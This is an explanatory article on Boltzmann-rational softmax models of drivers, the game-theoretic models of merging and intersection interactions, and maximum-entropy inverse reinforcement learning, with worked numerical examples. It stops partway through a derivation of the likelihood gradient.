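# Boltzmann-rational models of drivers in traffic interactions, and how their rewards are learned from behaviour

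## How can a driver's choice be written as a probability?

Two cars approach a merge at about the same time, one on the main road and one on the ramp. The driver on the ramp can go, pulling in ahead of the other car, or yield and pull in behind it. A Boltzmann-rational model gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. The driver usually takes the better option, and takes the worse one less often as the gap in value grows. The name comes from the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, which also uses an exponential to relate the probability of a physical state to its energy.

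Engineers of automated cars use Boltzmann-rational models to predict what a nearby driver will do next. Researchers also use them to infer from recorded driving what drivers care about, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Both uses rely on the same few concepts.

### Reward, features and value

A reward function scores each moment of driving. It is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of the driving such as speed, acceleration or distance to another car. The weights express how much of one feature the driver would give up for another, for instance how much closer to the other car the driver would get to save a second. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) note in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* that a deep neural network can replace the weighted sum, in which case the network's trained weights play the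 same role.

A trajectory is the sequence of a car's positions and speeds over a few seconds, and its score is the sum of the rewards along it. Suppose that by pulling in ahead, the ramp driver gains 3 points for progress and loses 1 point for passing close to the other car, for a score of 2. By yielding, the driver gains 2 points for progress and loses 1 point for braking, for a score of 1. A real model with a dozen features calculates scores in the same way.

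At any instant, though, the driver only commits to the next action, and what that action is worth depends on what follows. Braking now is unpleasant but may open a comfortable gap two seconds later. The value of an action, which the literature writes as Q, takes this into account. In the form that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for economics and machine learning alike, it is

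Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s is the current traffic situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next situation. V(s′) is the value of being in s′, E is an average over the ways the situation could develop, and the discount factor γ is the weight on reward one step later. The equation is recursive because V(s′) depends on the values of the actions available at s′.

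### The softmax formula

Given the values, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. The function that turns a list of values into probabilities in this way is the softmax. The number β is the rationality parameter, and it sets how strongly differences in value govern the choice. With Q(go) = 2 and Q(yield) = 1, the formula works out as follows.

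| β | exp(βQ(go)) | exp(βQ(yield)) | P(go) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 403.4 | 20.1 | 0.95 |

At β = 0, the values have no effect and the driver goes with probability 1/2. As β increases, the probability of going, the higher-valued option, approaches 1 and the model approaches ordinary maximisation. A negative β would describe a driver who favours the worse option, which is mathematically possible but rarely useful.

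With two options, the formula simplifies to P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(go) − Q(yield)))). Only the difference between the values matters, so adding 10 points to both doesn't change the probability. Multiplying both by 10 does change it, unless β is divided by 10. The size of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, which makes it hard to estimate both from the same data.

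Some models apply the softmax to whole trajectories instead of single actions, replacing Q with the trajectory's summed reward. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) uses this form with costs instead of rewards, so a trajectory's probability falls exponentially with its total cost. When trajectories vary continuously, as a car's do, the sum in the denominator becomes an integral over every trajectory the driver could have taken. Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a realistic road, so researchers approximate it.

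### Three derivations

Psychology, economics and information theory each provide an argument for using an exponential rather than some other increasing function. These arguments rest on quite different assumptions about how people choose.

The choice axiom, proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. If a driver chooses going over yielding at odds of 3 to 1, the odds must still be 3 to 1 when the driver can also move onto the shoulder to wait. This property is usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. The axiom implies that each option a has a positive number v(a) such that the probability of choosing it is P(a) = v(a) / Σ v(a′), where the sum is over all available options.

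The softmax also requires v to be the exponential of a reward, which nothing so far implies. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) adds this as an assumption. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives it from a stronger version of the axiom, in which the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two values, and the better option always gets the higher probability. If option a is better than b by d₁, and b is better than c by d₂, then a is better than c by d₁ + d₂. Since P(a)/P(c) equals P(a)/P(b) times P(b)/P(c), the function ψ that converts value differences into probability ratios must satisfy ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂). The only increasing functions that do so are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd), where the argument does not determine the value of β.

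The argument from IIA for the exponential also needs at least three options. With two, there is only one ratio of probabilities, and Pitis points out that any rule in which the chance of going rises with the value difference will satisfy IIA. The exponential is therefore a convention when the driver only chooses between going and yielding. It is better justified when the same rule has to cover more options, such as a range of accelerations, as it does in most driving models. However, Pitis is concerned with how an artificial agent ought to choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe people, and IIA's appeal as a design principle is not evidence that drivers obey it.

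Economists derived the formula from random utility, an idea dating back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. In this account the driver makes no mistakes and always takes the option with the highest total utility, U(a) = Q(a) + ε(a). The observer sees only Q. The term ε(a) stands for everything missing from the recording, such as a child in the back seat, an appointment, or a glance in the mirror that came too late. The driver goes whenever ε(yield) − ε(go) is smaller than Q(go) − Q(yield), so the probability of going depends on how the unobserved terms are distributed.

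If the unobserved terms follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model, which has no convenient formula for more than two options. McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that terms which are independent across options and identically distributed produce Luce's rule only if they follow one particular distribution, which he calls Weibull and is now called Gumbel. Up to a shift, the probability that a Gumbel term falls below y is exp(−exp(−y/σ)), where σ is its scale. The choice probabilities are then exactly the softmax with β = 1/σ. In the merge example, the unobserved terms overturn a one-point advantage 27 per cent of the time at β = 1. At β = 3, their scale is a third as large and they overturn it 5 per cent of the time.

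McFadden also notes that one person who redraws the unobserved terms at every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes, each of whom chooses once. This matters for traffic data because a camera above a merge typically records thousands of drivers, each for a few seconds. If 27 per cent of them yield, that could be because each driver's choice varies from one occasion to the next or because about a quarter of drivers are consistently cautious, and we cannot tell which from these frequencies alone.

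In 1987 the economist John Rust extended McFadden's model from single choices to sequences of choices. The extension also requires that, given the next situation, its unobserved terms do not depend on the current ones, an assumption Rawat and Rust state explicitly. This looks doubtful for a sequence of decisions within one merge. A driver who is late for work is late throughout the merge, but a model that redraws the unobserved terms several times a second treats the repeated effects of that lateness as independent of each other.

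The maximum-entropy derivation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) starts from a person who satisfices, Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough. It doesn't depend on any claim about hidden reasons. It sets the average value of the person's choices some amount below the best available. With three or more options, many sets of probabilities usually have that average. The derivation uses the set with the greatest entropy, H = −Σ P(a) log P(a), on the principle that this set adds the fewest assumptions to what is known.

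One maximises H subject to two constraints, that the average value Σ P(a)Q(a) equals the fixed amount and that the probabilities add up to 1. Attaching a multiplier β to the constraint on value and setting the derivative with respect to each P(a) to zero gives log P(a) = βQ(a) + constant, which is the softmax again. Here β enforces the chosen average, and each average shortfall from the best option corresponds to one value of β. In the merge example, the best option is worth 2, and the average shortfall is 0.50 points at β = 0, 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 3.

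When the driver can only go or yield, the entropy argument is also not needed to determine the probabilities, because the average value already fixes them. An average value of 1.73 is possible only if the driver goes 73 per cent of the time.

Entropy is defined over a list of options that the modeller has to choose, so Jeon and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they present it as a way to model a satisficing human without adding other assumptions about the choice. For continuous choices, the modeller needs a reference measure, a convention about which options count as evenly spread, which Pitis describes as an additional modelling input. Spreading the ramp driver's options evenly over acceleration gives different probabilities from spreading them evenly over arrival times at the merge point, even with the same reward and the same β.

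The economic and information-theoretic accounts give the same probabilities but interpret β differently, and they also differ in how they explain the value of having a choice. In both, having both options open at the merge is worth V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(a)) to the driver. At β = 1 this is 2.31, more than the 2 points of the better option. On the random-utility account, the extra 0.31 is a real benefit, because unobserved reasons sometimes make an option better than its Q suggests and the driver takes advantage of it. Much of machine learning instead treats V as the average value of the choices, 1.73, plus a bonus of 0.58 for their entropy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and their doubt seems fair for human drivers.

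### From travel surveys to robots

Transport planners used this family of models long before anyone applied it to the movements of a car. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that in 1971 he proposed forecasting travel demand from the choices of individual travellers instead of from flows between traffic zones, using details such as the number of blocks to a bus stop. Those travellers chose between discrete, clearly different options, such as a bus and a car.

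Cognitive scientists have also used the softmax to model how people understand each other's actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people assume others tend to act rationally towards their goals, and use this assumption to infer the goal from the action. The softmax expresses this tendency mathematically. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) developed the idea into a general account of how observers infer beliefs and desires, which they called inverse planning. According to *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), most models in this tradition account for mistakes only through Boltzmann noise in the actions and do little to explain mistaken plans or goals.

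Robotics took the formula from maximum-entropy methods and cognitive science, and Fisac and colleagues credit both when they introduce it, with β multiplying Q as above. In their example, a small quadcopter has to fly through a room where a person is walking. The person's reward is minus the distance walked, so the value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then remaining to the goal. Steps straight towards the goal therefore get high probability, and detours get low probability. The driving literature uses the same model, with a driver in place of the walker and a sum of driving features in place of the distance. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot. This simplification is tolerable for a small drone but poor for a car at a merge.

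### Near-copies of the same manoeuvre

The main formal objection to the softmax concerns IIA, and it is almost as old as Luce's axiom. Suppose the ramp driver has one trajectory for going and one for yielding, and the two have equal value. The softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. Now add two more trajectories for going, which have the same value and differ from the first by a slightly firmer press on the accelerator. Each of the four options now gets 1/4, so the probability that the driver goes has risen to 3/4, even though nothing about the road or the driver's preferences has changed.

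Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960, and McFadden illustrates it with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. If people are indifferent between the two on average, adding a second bicycle in another colour should leave the pony chosen half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. The softmax gives each option a third. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic" in many choice situations.

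The difficulty comes from assuming that the unobserved terms are independent, not from the Gumbel distribution. McFadden shows that any model that uses only the average value of each option, and ignores how alike the options are, has the same difficulty, including a probit model with independent terms. A driver with some unrecorded reason to get ahead of the other car has that reason for every version of going, so the unobserved terms of the three "go" trajectories should be correlated. Wise and Hausman therefore built a probit model that allows such correlations.

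Another fix from economics, the nested logit model, keeps the softmax but groups the options. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* applied it to housing, and Pitis recommends it where options come in clusters. At the merge, the driver would choose between going and yielding with one rationality parameter, then among the versions of the chosen manoeuvre with a second, higher one. If the two parameters are equal, the model becomes the ordinary softmax and the chance of going is 3/4. If the second is twice the first, the chance falls to 0.63, and it approaches 1/2 as the second grows. The modeller has to decide in advance which trajectories belong together. This is easy for going and yielding but much harder for a car that could drift between lanes in many ways.

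This problem is common when the options are trajectories. Bobu and colleagues point out that trajectories form a continuum, so near-copies are always present, and some regions of the continuum are more crowded than others. In practice, a program samples a finite set of trajectories to compute the denominator of the formula, so the predicted chance of going depends partly on how many samples happen to involve going.

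Their own repair, which they call LESS, needs no predefined groups. It divides the exponential weight of each trajectory by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its total reward with β included, and s is a similarity score. The score is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. A bandwidth parameter, fitted automatically to the sampled trajectories, sets how quickly the score falls. If the three "go" trajectories are nearly identical, each one's weight is divided by 3, so together they count as one option and the chance of going returns to 1/2.

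Bobu and colleagues tested this in a browser study with 80 recruits, three of whom failed an attention check. Participants chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. In the control condition, one good path led round the left side and one round the right, and 47.5 per cent of participants went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. The softmax predicts, from the control result, that 23 per cent of this second group would go left, while LESS predicts no change from 47.5 per cent. The observed share was 41 per cent, which differed statistically significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

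This is decent evidence against the plain softmax but weaker evidence for LESS, because only 37 people saw the crowded grid, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate error in LESS's predictions. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over the other two, which neither model predicted.

The advantage of LESS is less clear when the aim is to infer a reward from behaviour. In a second study, 12 people guided a robot arm through household tasks, such as carrying a coffee mug without passing over a laptop. Bobu and colleagues repeated each inference with ten different samples of alternative trajectories to test how much the result depended on the sample. With a single demonstration of the laptop task and up to 100 sampled alternatives, LESS gave more consistent results than the ordinary softmax, but this advantage disappeared at 300 or more. When they pooled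 the demonstrations of all 12 people, the ordinary softmax was more consistent. They could not tell whether it was also more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. Recordings of traffic usually pool many drivers, so this result is a reason for caution about using LESS for driving without changes.

LESS also depends on a list of features fixed beforehand, because it measures similarity by those features. It still did better than the softmax in simulations where the inference lacked two features that affected which paths the simulated person considered alike, but Bobu and colleagues treat that result with caution. If the list omits a difference that people see between two trajectories, LESS will group together options that people consider distinct. For a ramp driver, arriving at the merge point half a second later could be such a difference, since it matters little on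 an empty road but is decisive when another car is about to fill the gap.

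## How does one driver's choice take account of the other driver?

The softmax formula needs a value for each option, and at a merge the value of going depends on what the other driver does. Pulling in ahead has a high value if the car on the main road makes room, but is dangerous if that car keeps coming. The fixed values of 2 and 1 in the earlier example left out this dependence. A model of two drivers needs an assumption about what each expects the other to do. Modellers mostly choose between a fixed forecast of the other car, a leader who commits and a follower who responds, an equilibrium in which both drivers' expectations are correct, and a chain of reasoning that stops after a few steps.

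A small game shows how much depends on this choice. Each driver either goes or yields, and receives the following payoff:

| Own choice | Other driver goes | Other driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −4 | 2 |
| Yield | 0 | −1 |

If both drivers go, they brake hard or collide. If both yield, they lose time and still have to decide who goes first. Real merges are seldom this symmetric, but the symmetry makes the difficulty easy to see.

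Let q be the probability that the other driver goes. Going is then worth −4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 6q, and yielding is worth −(1 − q) = q − 1. The difference is 3 − 7q, so with β = 1 the softmax gives

P(go) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 7q)))

Going is the better option whenever q is below 3/7. The interaction assumptions differ in where q comes from.

### A fixed forecast

The simplest method is to predict the other car's movement first and then treat the prediction as fixed. If the main-road car is predicted to keep coming, q = 1 and the ramp driver goes with probability 0.02. If the prediction gives even odds of that, q = 0.5 and the ramp driver goes with probability 0.38.

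*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) says that automated cars at the time usually used one program to predict the paths of nearby cars and another to plan around them, as if nothing the automated car did could change those paths. Even a very good forecast of this kind cannot depend on a choice that the planner has yet to make. If the main-road driver would ease off on seeing the ramp car edge forward, a forecast that ignores the ramp car's move will miss the slowdown. The resulting driving is often too cautious and sometimes unsafe. Roboticists call the extreme case the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in a crowd stops because every way through looks blocked.

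### A leader and a follower

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds. Suppose the main-road driver leads and commits to going. The ramp driver compares −4 for going with 0 for yielding, and yields with probability 0.98. A leader who anticipates this response values going at 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × (−4), or about 1.89. If the leader yielded, the follower would go with probability 0.95, and yielding would be worth about −0.05 to the leader. A leader who maximises expected reward therefore goes, while a leader who chooses by softmax, as the follower does, goes with probability 0.87.

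Leading is an advantage, but the payoffs don't determine who leads. Sarkar and Czarnecki (*Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, 2020) argue that the leader-follower assumption can work for a lane change. Where the roles are unclear, as when one car turns right on red while another approaches, they model both drivers as choosing at the same time. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, 2020) add that a strict order of leaders and followers requires the leaders to announce their plans, which is hard to arrange between people and robots.

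How far ahead the follower is assumed to see also matters. Some planners model the human driver as knowing the automated car's path for the next few seconds and adapting to all of it. Fisac and colleagues argue that this only reverses the error of the fixed forecast, since the human now treats the automated car's path as unchangeable. A car that plans this way may pull out too readily, and the human may not make way in time.

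A model can also have a leader and a follower without any real interaction between them. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) models cut-ins, which are lane changes into a small gap that force the driver behind to react. The paper describes its method as a quantal response equilibrium but solves a leader-follower game, in which the driver cutting in anticipates a softmax response from the driver behind. However, in three of the model's four versions, cutting in has the same value whether or not the other driver yields. In the merge game, this would mean replacing both the −4 and the 2 with the same number. The predicted response has no effect on the decision to cut in, so the accuracy of those three versions is not evidence that drivers anticipate each other.

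### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, proposed a solution that needs no leader. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player makes softmax choices and correctly anticipates the other players' choice probabilities. McKelvey and Palfrey's definition also allows other kinds of random error, but driving models nearly always use the softmax form.

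If both drivers in the merge game go with the same probability p, then p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 7p)))

The unknown p is on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve for it numerically. At p = 0.4 the right-hand side is 0.55, which is greater than p, and at p = 0.5 it is 0.38, which is less than p. The two sides are equal at about p = 0.455.

A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium of this game, each driver goes with probability 3/7, or about 0.43, because the other driver then expects the same payoff from going as from yielding. The probability under QRE is closer to 0.5, and it gets closer as β decreases.

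Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe the same shift in a laboratory game with a similar structure. Two players earned nothing if they made the same choice, but if they chose differently, one earned 6 and the other earned 2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each player chooses the less favourable option 25 per cent of the time. QRE with β = 0.4 predicts about 40 per cent, and the players chose it 37 per cent of the time. They could not communicate, whereas drivers can see each other's position and speed, so the result is better evidence for the formula than for any particular prediction about merging.

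Researchers disagree about whether any behaviour could refute QRE. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that it can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in any game where the players choose at the same time, even under strong restrictions on the unobserved terms in the payoffs. Goeree and colleagues reply that this flexibility disappears under the usual assumption that the unobserved terms are independent and identically distributed, because the better option must then have a probability above 1/2. In the merge game, the probability of going in any symmetric QRE must therefore lie between 3/7 and 1/2, whatever β is, so a population of identical drivers who went 30 per cent of the time would refute it. The reply is convincing for laboratory games with known payoffs but weaker for traffic, where an unrecorded reason such as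 lateness can consistently favour going.

The merge game also has two other equilibria at β = 1. In one, the main-road driver goes with probability 0.94 and the ramp driver with probability 0.03. The ramp driver holds back because the main-road driver will almost certainly go, and the main-road driver goes because the ramp driver will almost certainly hold back. In the other, the roles are reversed. These ordered equilibria resemble the leader-follower outcome, although neither driver has committed to anything. They exist only if the choices are precise enough. When β is below about 0.57, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one.

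### Level-k reasoning

Equilibrium requires correct expectations, which is a lot to ask of two strangers with a few seconds to decide. Level-k models replace it with a limited chain of reasoning. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule and ignores what others might do. A level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on. The usual version has each level maximise, but the responses can also be softmax. With β = 1, the probabilities of going in the merge game are:

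| Level | If level 0 chooses at random | If level 0 always goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

Successive levels alternate between cautious and bold driving, and the results depend heavily on the modeller's choice of level 0. With further reasoning, the odd levels in both columns approach 0.03 and the even levels approach 0.94. These are the probabilities in the ordered equilibria, not in the symmetric QRE.

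Level-k predictions go wrong when the other driver is not exactly one level below. If level 0 always goes, a level-2 driver expects to meet a cautious level-1 driver, so when two level-2 drivers meet, both will go 90 per cent of the time. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021) make this objection to fixed levels in *Act to Reason*, and add that real drivers adapt to one another during an encounter. In their model, a driver reselects a level at every moment based on the surrounding traffic, then takes an action from that level's policy. They tested the model in a simulated highway merge, with a road layout and typical speeds from recordings of Interstate 80 in California, and report more realistic outcomes than with fixed levels.

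Whether level-k or QRE suits drivers better depends partly on experience. Goeree and colleagues compare the two using an experiment in which pairs of sellers set prices. In its more competitive version, the first three levels of reasoning predicted prices of 88 to 90, and the average in the first round was 88. Prices then fell as people learned, and the average over the ten rounds was just under 70, closer to the QRE prediction of 78 than to the level-k predictions. Drivers resemble both the inexperienced and the experienced sellers, since they may have merged thousands of times but have usually never met the other driver.

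### What several equilibria mean for prediction

With three equilibria, the payoffs and β together are not enough to predict who goes first. If each ordered equilibrium occurs half the time, each driver goes in 48 or 49 per cent of encounters, close to the 45 or 46 per cent in the symmetric equilibrium. However, both drivers go in 21 per cent of encounters in the symmetric equilibrium and in only 2.5 per cent in the ordered ones. This difference is crucial for safety, but someone who recorded only how often each driver went could hardly detect it.

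The equilibria also differ in their value to the drivers. The symmetric one is worth about −0.63 to each. In an ordered one, the driver who usually goes gets 1.68 and the driver who usually yields gets −0.15, so even the second driver is better off than under symmetry. The two drivers still disagree about which order to adopt. If each acts according to the order that puts them first, both go 89 per cent of the time. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) finds the same problem in a two-car intersection game, which always has at least one equilibrium in which neither car randomises and generally has several such equilibria. Different equilibria suit different cars, and the cars' actions may not form an equilibrium. *Quantum game models for interaction-aware decision-making in automated driving* (2025) describes a merging game with two equilibria, where the standard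 selection rules do not determine which to choose.

McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the softmax version of QRE selects one Nash equilibrium in almost every game as the errors shrink to zero. To find it, one starts from random choice at β = 0 and follows the equilibrium continuously as β increases. In the symmetric merge game, this path leads to the symmetric equilibrium, but a small advantage for one driver changes that. Suppose the main-road driver gets 3 instead of 2 for going while the other yields. At β = 0.5, the only equilibrium then has the main-road driver going 72 per cent of the time and the ramp driver 27 per cent, and increasing β leads to the equilibrium in which the main-road driver goes first. However, there's no obvious reason why two drivers would use this procedure to decide who goes first.

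Another approach is to watch the other driver. Peters and colleagues simulate a robot crossing paths with two people, where each pair has to settle on which side to pass. The robot's program searches for equilibria from many starting strategies, gives more weight to those that better predict the movements it observes, and adopts the robot's part in the most likely one. In the merge game, if the two ordered equilibria are equally likely at first and the main-road driver then chooses to go, the probability of the equilibrium in which that driver goes first rises to 0.97. In the simulations, this method improved the robot's predictions and increased everyone's rewards. It assumes that the people have already agreed on an equilibrium among themselves and that the robot will fit in. With one human driver at a merge, this means letting the human decide the order.

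### Comparisons using real traffic

Sarkar and Czarnecki compared 25 models using drone recordings of a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. The recordings contained 3,649 vehicles, and the researchers constructed 12,526 games from the drivers turning left or right. In some models, drivers ignored the others' interests and considered only the best or worst that could happen. Other models mixed such drivers with level-1 drivers. In the models that fitted best, drivers aimed for a Nash equilibrium without randomisation and made softmax errors around it.

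This is some evidence that drivers reason about each other's choices of manoeuvre, but it does not show that they follow QRE, which was not among the 25 models. Drivers in QRE allow for each other's errors, whereas those in Sarkar and Czarnecki's models assume that the others will make none. The models also measure a driver's error from the nearest equilibrium. In the merge game, going belongs to one equilibrium and yielding to the other, so neither would count as an error and each would have a probability of 1/2 at any β. Measuring error this leniently may account for some of the good fit.

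Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality*, fitted a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to 819 video frames of left-turning cars meeting oncoming ones at two intersections in Florida. For each of the two cars, the model predicted the driver's acceleration category correctly about 79 per cent of the time. This probably overstates the model's accuracy, because they kept the version that did best on the test data. They report no matching figure for a Nash model.

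In simulations by Lian and colleagues, the choice of solution could change which car was predicted to go first. A left-turning car and an oncoming car each approached at 10.8 km/h, about 23 metres from the point where their paths crossed. In the Nash model, the oncoming car braked and let the other turn first. In the QRE model, the oncoming car went first while the left-turning car crept forward. Lian and colleagues consider the QRE outcome more lifelike. Over 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting positions and speeds, the QRE model produced 19 collisions and the Nash model 23, too small a difference to show that either is safer.

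### From one choice to five seconds

In a real merge, each driver makes a series of small choices and can respond to what the other has just done. A prediction that both drivers go in 21 per cent of encounters would be far too high as a crash rate, but it is more plausible if "go" only means pressing the accelerator for the next half second.

Fisac and colleagues extend the leader-follower game to many steps. The automated car leads and the human follows, but only for one step at a time. At each step, the human sees the automated car's current action and makes a softmax choice in response. The solution works backwards from the end, as in the value equation for a single driver, with separate values for the automated car (A) and the human (H):

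Q_H(s, a_A, a_H) = r_H(s, a_A, a_H) + V_H(s′)

P(a_H | s, a_A) ∝ exp(βQ_H(s, a_A, a_H))

Q_A(s, a_A) = Σ P(a_H | s, a_A) · [r_A(s, a_A, a_H) + V_A(s′)]

The sum in the last line runs over the human's actions. All values beyond the final step are zero. For each traffic situation s and each action of the automated car, the program calculates the human's values, converts them into probabilities and uses these to average the automated car's value over the human's possible responses. It then selects the automated car's best action and uses the resulting values V_A and V_H in the calculation for the step before. V_H is the average over the human's choices, without the extra amount for keeping options open that appears in the random-utility account.

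The merge game gives a two-step example. Suppose that at the last step the automated car is in a position to lead. As before, this is worth 1.89 to the car and −0.07 to the human. One step earlier, the human can either allow this or accelerate to close the gap, which reduces the human's reward by 1. If the gap closes, the automated car has to wait, which is worth 0 to the car and 2 to the human. Closing the gap is therefore worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the human, who does so with probability about 0.74. The automated car's expected reward one step earlier is only 0.48, because the human may close the gap.

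Naming a leader at every step also removes the problem of several equilibria, but only because the model assumes who leads. McKelvey and Palfrey's extension to games with several moves, *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), makes every player's choices noisy, whereas here the automated car always maximises its reward.

Laboratory evidence suggests that anticipated noise affects early moves. Goeree and colleagues discuss the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing sum or to pass. Without noise, a first player who reasons backward from the last move would take immediately. In a four-move experiment, people took at 7 per cent of first moves, rising to 75 per cent at the last. A noisy backward recursion, using a choice rule related to the softmax but based on payoff ratios, reproduced this rise, with fitted rates of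 16 and 69 per cent.

Fisac and colleagues calculate 5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.5 seconds. Tracking the full positions, speeds and headings of both cars would make the calculation too large, so they keep only a few quantities. The simpler version tracks the distance between the cars along the road, their relative speed and the automated car's position across the lanes, on a grid of about 74,000 situations. A second version also tracks the human's position across the lanes, and its grid has about 227,000.

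The automated car uses a second planner, with a realistic model of steering, to work out the next half second in steps of 0.1 seconds, rather than following the actions from this coarse game directly. The planner adds V_A, calculated in advance and stored in a table, to the score of each short trajectory. This terminal value accounts for what might happen after the half second ends, so it guides the car towards positions that are good for the longer interaction.

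The method was tested in three simulated case studies on a two-lane highway. The automated car was rewarded for driving in the left lane, for being ahead of the human driver and for going slightly faster than the human driver.

| Case study | Short-horizon planner alone | With the terminal value |
|---|---|---|
| Easy merge: the car starts ahead, in the right lane | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
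| Hard merge: the car starts behind, in the right lane | Passes the human but stays in the right lane | Passes and merges in front |
| Overtaking: the car starts behind, in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Changes lane, passes and returns, in the simpler version |

In the overtaking case, the more detailed version first drove up close behind the human to encourage a lane change, and would overtake on the right if that failed. The simpler version reached almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as successful if the automated car got in front, so a successful manoeuvre could still be inconsiderate. They point out that the designer can change this through the reward.

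The improvement doesn't seem to come only from looking further ahead. The short-horizon planner still failed to overtake when it planned 2 seconds ahead and started its search from several trajectories. It modelled the human as knowing its plan in advance. Behind a simulated human who held a steady 24 metres per second, it kept predicting that the human would speed up, and had to brake abruptly. The result also depended on the rationality parameter, β. In the coarse game, the automated car overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because a less predictable human made a collision more likely.

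The simulated human in the main tests was another trajectory-planning program, which correctly predicted the automated car's movements for the next half second. The case studies therefore show what the method makes the automated car do, but not whether people respond as the model predicts.

All three involve only two cars. The theory extends to more, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars, and Fisac and colleagues limit the method to pairs. Lian and colleagues propose splitting busier scenes into separate two-car games. Treating cars in pairs can miss important constraints at a crowded merge, where a main-road driver who is willing to brake for the ramp car may be unable to because a truck is close behind.

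## How is a reward function recovered from recorded driving?

The merge examples used made-up rewards. To predict real drivers, researchers must estimate the reward function's weights from recordings, which contain positions and speeds but not motives. The simplest methods do this for one driver at a time. They assume the other cars move as recorded or by a fixed rule, and don't model them as drivers with their own rewards.

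### Many rewards fit the same driving

Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. A driver on a ramp who yields may dislike getting close to other cars, dislike hard acceleration, or have no preferences at all, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues therefore call recovering a driver's exact reward weights an ill-posed problem.

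Assuming that real drivers always act optimally is also too strict. If a driver yields at a gap on Monday and takes an identical gap on Tuesday, both choices can be optimal only if yielding and going have exactly the same value.

Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004 to match the average features of the driver's trajectories instead of looking for the exact weights. Because the total reward is a weighted sum of features, a model that matches these averages earns the same average reward as the driver, whatever the true weights are. Many probability distributions over trajectories match the averages, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy.

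### The likelihood and its gradient

The derivation follows the maximum-entropy argument for the softmax, but with a constraint on the average of each feature instead of a single constraint on the average value. Each constraint has its own multiplier, and the multipliers serve as the weights w of the reward function. The result is

P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here f(ξ) lists the total of each feature along the trajectory ξ, and w · f(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ξ′)) over every trajectory ξ′ the driver could have taken. The formula is the softmax over trajectories with β set to 1, since a larger β would have the same effect as larger weights.

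The log probability of a recorded trajectory is w · f(ξ) − log Z(w). Adding this up over all the recordings gives the log-likelihood L(w), and the best weights are those that maximise it. To find them, a program needs the gradient, which is the slope of L with respect to each weight. The slope of w · f(ξ) is f(ξ), and the slope of log Z(w) is

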